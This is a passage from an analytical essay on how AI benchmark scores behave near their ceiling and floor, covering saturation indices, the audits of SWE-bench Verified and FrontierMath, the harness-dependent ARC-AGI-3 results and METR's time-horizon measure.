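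In ordinary sampling theory, m would be the number of items on the test. By default, the study uses the square root of that number, so 400 items count as 20. Some benchmarks have a few dozen items and others several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size. That concern is reasonable, but the square root is a compromise that no theory of measurement requires. The table shows the effect of the square root when the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 400 items.

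| Items counted | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 points | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| 20 (default) | 7.5 points | 0.27 | 0.93 | Very high |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 1.19 | 0.24 | Low |

The same two scores can put a benchmark in the highest of the study's five bands or in the second lowest, depending on how many items are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the band that the default had given them, yet the two rankings correlated at 0.92. The index is therefore fairly good evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but poor evidence of how many are saturated. The study's headline count is 29 of 60 with high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Counting every item can only lower a benchmark's index, so it could reduce these numbers but not raise them.

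A low index also doesn't mean that the top models differ reliably. The gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and by then the index has fallen to 0.02. In the example, the two-point gap isn't significant even with all 400 items counted.

Both models answer the same items, but the formula treats them as if they had taken separate tests. Comparing them item by item can be much more precise. If the fifth-best model failed the same 20 items as the best one and eight more, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors. If the two models failed none of the same items, it would be about 1.2. Telling these cases apart requires item-level results, not just total scores.

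The index also does not measure distance from the maximum possible score, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in its place. The best model is therefore at the ceiling by definition. On 400 items, top scores of 30% and 28% give an index of 0.98, higher than the 0.93 for top scores of 95% and 93%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated rather than saturated.

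In an analysis of all the benchmarks' properties together, age and test size had the most consistent links with the index. Saturation was high or very high for 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this simple trend is not statistically significant. Larger tests had lower indices, partly because of the formula. With scores of 95% and 93%, increasing the test from 400 to 40,000 items lowers the index from 0.93 to 0.49 without any change in the models.

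Many benchmark designers keep their questions private so that the answers can't leak into training data. Akhtar and colleagues found that this didn't measurably protect against saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. The study also found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks, and this comparison is better founded because it included 28 of one kind and 31 of the other. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

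### What one more point is worth

A model that improves from 98% to 99% halves its failure rate and roughly doubles its odds of success, from 49:1 to 99:1. A model that improves from 50% to 67% also roughly doubles its odds, from 1:1 to 2:1. If all items are equally difficult and the Rasch model holds, both models gained about 0.7 logits in ability. Comparing percentage points would make the second model's improvement look 17 times as large.

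But a gain from 98% to 99% is far harder to establish than a gain from 50% to 67%. On a 400-item test, the first takes four more correct answers and the second takes 68. Chance alone typically moves the number of correct answers by about 3 for a model at 98% and by about 10 for a model at 50%. The gain near the top is therefore less than one and a half times the chance variation, while the gain in the middle is nearly seven times as large as the chance variation there. This is another form of the loss of information near the ceiling.

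Faulty items distort scores near the maximum more than luck does. Suppose that four of the 400 items have a wrong official answer, and that a model fails those four and four sound items, for a score of 98%. One successor learns to solve the four sound items. Another learns nothing new about the subject but picks up the four wrong official answers from its training data. Both now score 99% and appear to have made the same large gain on the log-odds scale. If eight items were faulty, a model that always answered correctly could score no higher than 98%, and real progress beyond that point would not show in the score.

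Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, from wrong answers to leaked questions, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for suspicious questions without having to read them. They asked each model in a series of increasing ability every question 20 times, and flagged the questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. Across three series of models, they flagged 48% to 58% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 4% to 8% in MATH, a set of competition problems.

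A flag only marks a question for review. Stronger models may do worse on a sound question if it requires something the rest of the test doesn't measure. The results also depend on which models are tested. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 4% of questions were flagged with one series of models and 28% with another.

Near the ceiling, differences in scores depend on a handful of items, so a small lead means little without an error estimate. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*). The lack of these in most papers is a problem for construct validity as well as precision, because readers can't interpret a difference in scores as a difference in ability without first ruling out chance.

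### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark with 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers later resolved. A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change resolves the issue without breaking anything else. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed the faulty ones.

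Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

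In 49 of these, the tests require details of the official solution. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix with a differently named function fails. In 26 others, the tests check for features that the issue doesn't request. The last seven have various other faults.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The highest attainable score would be 83.6% if their tests rejected every correct solution, but a faulty test can still accept some. A programmer might happen to choose the name that the tests expect, or add the unrequested feature because it seems useful. A model might have been trained on the official solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned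 that the software had introduced such a parameter around that version.

A model that scored above 84% would therefore have passed some faulty tasks, but the score would not show how. A model with a higher score also might not be better at programming. One that passed all 418 other tasks and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, while one that passed 390 of the others and 50 faulty ones would score 88%. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would show this difference.

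OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the benchmark in training. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over up to 15 turns, and each model reproduced the official fix or the task wording for at least some items. This is good evidence that exposure occurred, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added to the models' scores. The published examples do not prove OpenAI's conclusion that gains "increasingly reflect" exposure.

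*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in which four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models. They rejected roughly half of those that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had once accepted, without knowing which patches came from people, and approved only 68% of these. After METR adjusted for that strictness, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Many rejections concerned code quality, and the models, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after feedback. The tests can therefore be too lenient as well as too strict. OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would mostly have missed the lenient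 tests.

The two investigations seem to disagree about how strict the tests are. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Although the sample is small, this result is hard to reconcile with a rate much above 19%. However, OpenAI's reviewers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether it had rejected a patch they would have merged. A model that fails a faulty test may have written a bad patch anyway. OpenAI had also selected tasks with frequent failures, and faulty tests should be concentrated among those tasks.

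Neither result justifies relying on small differences between top scores. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it had earlier put the error rate at only 5% to 10%. It also reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded its harness, the software through which a model receives a task, uses tools and submits its answer. Near the ceiling, such a change can affect a score by more than the difference between two models.

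OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which had the same problem. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some had tests so lax that incomplete solutions passed, so the faults could raise scores as well as lower them. According to the software vendor Morph, the data company Scale released a validated version with 642 public tasks on 22 September 2026.

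### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology outlet QbitAI (2026). Later that year, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) reports a record of 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 97.6% for the new model.

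The test changed between the last two scores. Epoch AI had already found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one in the grading program and one in the problem statement. Two versions of GPT-5.2 got both problems right after the correction, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page. Two problems are worth about four percentage points in a tier with 48 private problems. In May, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gave the final share after human review as 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven of the original 50, leaving two public and 41 private problems. A score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

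The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from different tests. The best model of July 2025 had solved two or three of the 50 problems. Even if it would also have solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have had at most 15 of 43, or 35%. Most of the rise to 97.6% must therefore reflect better performance rather than the correction. The size of the gain on the log-odds scale is much less certain. It is about 6.6 logits starting from 5%, but about 4.3 starting from 35%. The upper score is also a source of uncertainty, because one more correct answer would have made it perfect and the gain infinite.

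Comparisons on the corrected set avoid this problem. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, from its competitor Anthropic, each score 87.8%, or 36 of 41 problems, four fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Even if GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did and four more, two equally able models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in eight.

Whether Tier 4 counts as saturated can depend on what it is used for. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra saturates the tier, and QbitAI reports that Epoch AI declared it saturated. However, the five models with scores in the same table range from 97.6% down to 73.2%. Putting those two scores into the index of Akhtar and colleagues gives about 0.18 with the default setting, which is in the low band. The tier still separates the best model from the fifth-best, which helps someone choosing among current models, but it is nearly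 useless for measuring how much the best model's successor improves.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that the solutions leaked into its models' training. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, the opposite of what training on the solutions would produce, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score also rules out a large failure on the held-back problems. Even if all seven deleted problems came from that group, the model can have missed at most one of the remaining 13.

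### When a full score means mastery

A saturated benchmark may still be working as intended, just as a driving test may be when every experienced driver scores 100%. Akhtar and colleagues argue that if a benchmark is sound and tests a clearly defined ability, scores that converge near its ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. They would replace or extend the benchmark only if the convergence hides differences that matter.

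Checking whether a particular full score deserves that reading starts with an audit of the answer key. The audit has to cover the items that models pass as well as those they fail, because tests that accept wrong answers show up among the passes. SWE-bench Verified has had a thorough audit only of its hard tasks, whereas FrontierMath has had a review of the whole set, which makes its high scores easier to trust.

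Fresh items provide a stronger check, because a model that has mastered a kind of task, rather than memorised the old items, should do about as well on new ones of equal difficulty. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because models might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original items but only 39% on the new ones, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The models may have done worse because they had seen the original items or because the new ones were harder. Separating the two explanations would require an independent measure of difficulty, such as the time that human experts need for each set. In either case, Astra's perfect score did not establish that it could exploit vulnerabilities in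 general.

The number of items also limits how strong a claim of mastery can be. At the 95% confidence level, a model that passes all 400 items of a test could still fail up to about 0.7% of similar items. A model that passes 40 of 41 items could fail up to about 11%. An 11% failure rate may be acceptable for a research assistant whose work an expert checks, but not for software that acts unsupervised.

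Even strong evidence of mastery applies only to the kind of task tested. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, scored only 3% on the conjectures, close to the floor. The Tier 4 problems have known answers that a short program can return, while the conjectures require complete proofs in a formal language, and some may be beyond any present method.

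## ARC-AGI-3 and scores near zero

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of whether near-zero scores can show how far models are from doing well, because scores on it rose well above zero within six months. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best language models scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Games without instructions

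ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that players must work out the rules instead of recalling them. The Foundation published 25 of the games and uses 55 harder, semi-private ones to test commercial models.

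The score rewards economy of action. If a model completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h actions, the level score is:

S = min(1, h/a)²

A model that needs twice the baseline number of actions gets 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count, so a model loses no credit for reasoning longer. A game's score is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

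To save money, the Foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%. A model that would have needed six times the human number scores zero on that level and never reaches the later ones.

For the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, though a typical person may fail many of them. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

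### From 0.37% to 62.7%

The Foundation first reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After the Foundation revised the scoring in April, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the 7.8% score scandalously low by human standards and scandalously high compared with other models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The 62.7% score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last column of the table converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

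| 2026 | Leading model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | −5.60 |
| April, rescored | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.29 |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.18 |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.47 |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.84 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | +0.52 |

The step from 0.37% to 0.50% is about 0.30 on the log-odds scale, as large as a step from 50% to 57.5%. But it reflects a different leading model and a new scoring rule, not progress. Opus 4.6 went from 0.25% to 0.50%, a gain of 0.70 on the same scale, although the model did not change. This is probably because the Foundation changed the human baseline from the second-lowest number of actions among the testers to the median, which is more lenient. Because the formula squares h/a, a baseline 41% higher is enough to double a low score.

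The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is about 5.8 in log-odds. The last three records in the table added 6, 22 and 33 percentage points, so the steps seem to grow. But in log-odds the steps were 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4, so they seem to shrink slightly. Whether progress on ARC-AGI-3 sped up therefore depends on the choice of scale.

The case for log-odds is weak here. The conversion assumes that scores follow a logistic response curve, which the Foundation doesn't claim, and it treats the score as a pass rate, although the score also depends on how many actions the model takes. A model that completes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, the same as a model that completes a quarter of the levels, by weight, at human efficiency. If the first model learns to use fewer actions, its score can rise to 100%, and its log-odds to infinity, even though it completes no additional levels.

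Scores near the floor also depend on very little play. If all 55 semi-private games had five levels, as in the worked example in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, completing one tutorial level at human efficiency would add 0.12 percentage points to the benchmark score. At that efficiency, a model could score about 0.37% by completing three tutorials in different games, or the first two levels of one game. It could get the same score by completing all 55 tutorials with a little over four times the human number of actions. A model that completed all 55 would understand something about every game, while one that completed three might have been lucky, since the designers accept that random play sometimes gets through a tutorial. The difference between 0.37% and 0.50% is equivalent to about one tutorial completed at human efficiency. xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.00%, which has no finite log-odds.

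Some of the later rise may also reflect practice with this kind of puzzle. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. When one of the games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. ARC Prize credited the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better logical reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

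### The same model at 99.9%

A language model playing a long game produces more text than it can take in at once, so the harness can keep only some of it. OpenAI, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, investigated in July and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

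OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning and using compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unreliable because Opus 5 played the harder semi-private games.

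ARC Prize used two harnesses when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use its developer's own context management, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's best scores on the semi-private games were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

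These two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a difference of 3.7 on the log-odds scale. The difference between the two best scores is 6.4, which is larger than the whole rise since April, though mostly because the log-odds scale stretches differences so much near 100%.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). The model may have done better without private reasoning because it worked through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize did not test this, but it would fit OpenAI's diagnosis that lost reasoning was the main problem.

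Retained reasoning and compaction add no information about the games. Astra must therefore have been able to work out nearly all the rules, and the Standard harness mostly limited how well it could retain them. The human testers did not have this limit, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels.

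Nobody has published a run of the March models with the Provider Adapter, so it is harder to tell whether the harness also caused their near-zero scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports a small experiment with Opus 4.6 and a harness from Duke University that let the model search its own history with Python code. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% both times. At least one of the zeros was therefore due to the way the model was tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's result was similarly mixed, since better memory tripled its score to 38.3% but left it far from Astra's.

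OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the settings customers use, and presents the 99.9% as evidence that Astra has saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies and says a future general intelligence should cope with it. But François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepts general-purpose settings open to all users and objects only to harnesses built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It calls Astra a step change but does not claim that the model is generally intelligent, since the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules.

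Both positions are reasonable as long as nobody mixes the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated widely next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%.

### The dispute over sudden emergence

Researchers had already argued about what scores near the floor mean. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), when scores rose sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that one could not predict such abilities by extrapolating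 from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they counted how many changes would turn the model's answer into the right one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, they also found that the smaller models' exact-match accuracy was low but above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

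The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a task has n steps, each succeeds independently with probability q, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of success is qⁿ. For 20 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, a model whose success rate per step improves from 50% to 70% will almost certainly score zero both times. If the rate then rises to 99%, its score will jump to 82%. Anyone who saw only the benchmark scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

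Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. Wei later defended the strict score as the one that matters for many tasks, because an almost correct sum is still wrong. This is a good point about usefulness, but it does little to show that the gains are unpredictable. If accuracy per step rises smoothly, forecasters can extrapolate it to calculate when the strict score will rise above the floor.

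In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Shengding Hu and colleagues (2023) showed that this can work without changing the scoring rule. They sampled answers from small models until one passed, which let them measure success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect, and used these rates to predict a larger model's performance on programming tasks.

Other results suggest that scoring isn't the whole explanation for sudden jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their error in predicting text. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until this error fell below a threshold, and for the multiple-choice tests the same pattern held under smoother measures. Strict scoring can make steady gains look like a jump, and it explains many of the early examples, but that doesn't show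 that every ability improves steadily.

### How far a near-zero score is from success

The same formula can be run backwards to ask what a score of 0.5% implies about the steps.

| Steps in the task | Accuracy per step at a score of 0.5% | Accuracy per step needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 87% |
| 20 | 77% | 97% |
| 100 | 95% | 99.3% |

A model that scores 0.5% on five-step tasks fails most of the steps, while one with the same score on 100-step tasks gets 95% of them right. The second model won't necessarily reach 50% sooner, though, because it still has to cut its error rate per step from about 5% to 0.7%, and the score doesn't show how hard that is.

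Steps in a task are not always independent. A model may notice an error and recover, or it may fail the whole task because it lacks one idea. ARC-AGI-3 looks more like the second case. ARC Prize found that once a model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to solve games inefficiently at first and improve later. A model that lacks one idea can score zero on a whole game, but it can get nearly full marks if it is given the idea or allowed to remember it.

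A near-zero score is evidence of what a model can do now. If a model completes none of 55 games, its success rate on similar games with the same harness is below about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. This helps someone decide whether to rely on the model today, but it doesn't show whether models will solve the task soon or only after years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, but its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, remained unsolved from 2019 to 2024, and models that answer without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026.

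To estimate how far a model scoring near zero is from solving the tasks, evaluators need results that vary among the failures. They can score intermediate steps, sample many attempts at each task, or add easier tasks of the same kind. Running the same model with a different harness is often the easiest check, and for ARC-AGI-3 it was also the most informative.

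## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by the length of human tasks

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in units of time, whereas a score on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to interpret apart from the games and the harness that produced it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take to complete tasks that, according to a fitted curve, the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, has a horizon of more than an hour and a half. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

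A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. The time a model takes doesn't enter the calculation, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

### From tasks to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can grade. It pays skilled people to attempt them under the same conditions as the models, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. Each model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

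METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. The fitting program looks for the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. The formula is easier to read as odds:

P / (1 − P) = (h/t)ᵝ

When t equals h, the odds are 1:1. An 80% chance means odds of 4:1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to a slope β of about 0.86. At that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% chance on a 12-minute task, a 20% chance on a five-hour task and a 12% chance on a ten-hour task.

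These percentages are averages over tasks of the same length, and individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds less information than running it on a new one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

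### Difficulty fixed in advance

In ordinary IRT, the analyst estimates both item difficulty and test-taker ability from the same answers. METR instead sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of its human time before any model attempts it. As a result, a model's horizon doesn't change when METR tests other models, and people who have never seen the test can understand the unit. But METR has to assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty anywhere on the scale.

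METR also gives each AI model its own slope, whereas the two-parameter IRT model gives each item its own. Two AI models' curves can therefore cross, with one ahead at 50% and the other at 80%. Suppose a model with a one-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.86 gets better at long tasks and no worse at short ones. Its 50% horizon might rise to 80 minutes while its slope falls to 0.6, and its 80% horizon would then drop from 12 minutes to 8. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, acknowledges this problem in a later note for METR and says there are too few tasks to fit a much more flexible curve.

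A simpler curve, with the same slope for all models, may work better. Nguyen and Fithian tried this, as a METR researcher had done before them, and compared its predictions with those from separate slopes on task families left out of the fitting. The common slope did better on 11 of 12 measures.

### From one second to eight hours

The first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Example |
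|---|---|---|---|
| Software atomic actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Convert data files by inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Write a fast program for a graphics chip |

HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of open-ended research engineering problems with no natural finishing point. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR assigned each problem a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A typical person would therefore pass a RE-Bench task only about half the time, whereas METR based the length of each HCAST task only on people who passed it.

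SWAA exists because early models were at the floor of the other two sources. GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, and GPT-3.5 scored 1% on HCAST. Without shorter tasks, METR could follow progress only from 2023 on, and its first estimates for that period had very wide error margins. SWAA separated the early models: GPT-2 scored 40%, GPT-3 scored 65% and GPT-3.5 scored 95%. GPT-2 can take in too little text at once to run on the longer tasks, so METR gave it zeros on them. Removing those zeros hardly changes the results.

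Every model from GPT-3.5 on scores near the ceiling on the short tasks, and few tasks fall between 30 seconds and four minutes. GPT-3.5 therefore passes almost every task below this gap and fails almost every task above it. In ordinary test linking, such results would show that the longer tasks are harder but not by how much. METR uses human completion times to estimate that difference.

But METR didn't time the SWAA and HCAST tasks in the same way. Its own employees did the SWAA tasks in a web application that started the clock after the general instructions. Outside contractors did the HCAST tasks, and a review of 50 recordings showed that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes they spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some SWAA tasks are also multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, but METR's curve has no lower limit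 to account for this. Kwa and colleagues say that this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Kwa concedes that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K, but argues that this does little harm because the slope of the long-run trend is similar whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. The arithmetic mostly supports him. To reach o3's 94 minutes in a little over six years, the horizon must have doubled every 5.5 months if it started at 0.5 seconds, or every 6.8 months if it started at 3 seconds. An error in GPT-2's horizon alone would change the slope less than this, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also help to determine the early part of the trend.

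An error shared by all the short tasks is more serious for claims that progress has accelerated. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on TH1. Going by the end points alone, horizons doubled every 6.7 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and every 6.1 months from GPT-4 to o3, so the pace hardly changed. If the SWAA tasks had been timed consistently and come out four times as long, GPT-2's horizon would be 8 seconds and the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be about 9 months. The same model results would then show a clear acceleration.

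### When human time and AI difficulty diverge

Longer tasks are harder for models on the whole. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates, partly because task lengths ranged from seconds to many hours. But a task can take people longer and still become easier for a model. In one HCAST task, people and models had to find a fact in a folder of research papers. METR made a messier version by replacing the file and folder names with meaningless ones and no longer naming the report that held the answer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", but the file used the name "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. In the messier version, it didn't have the phrase and searched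 more broadly.

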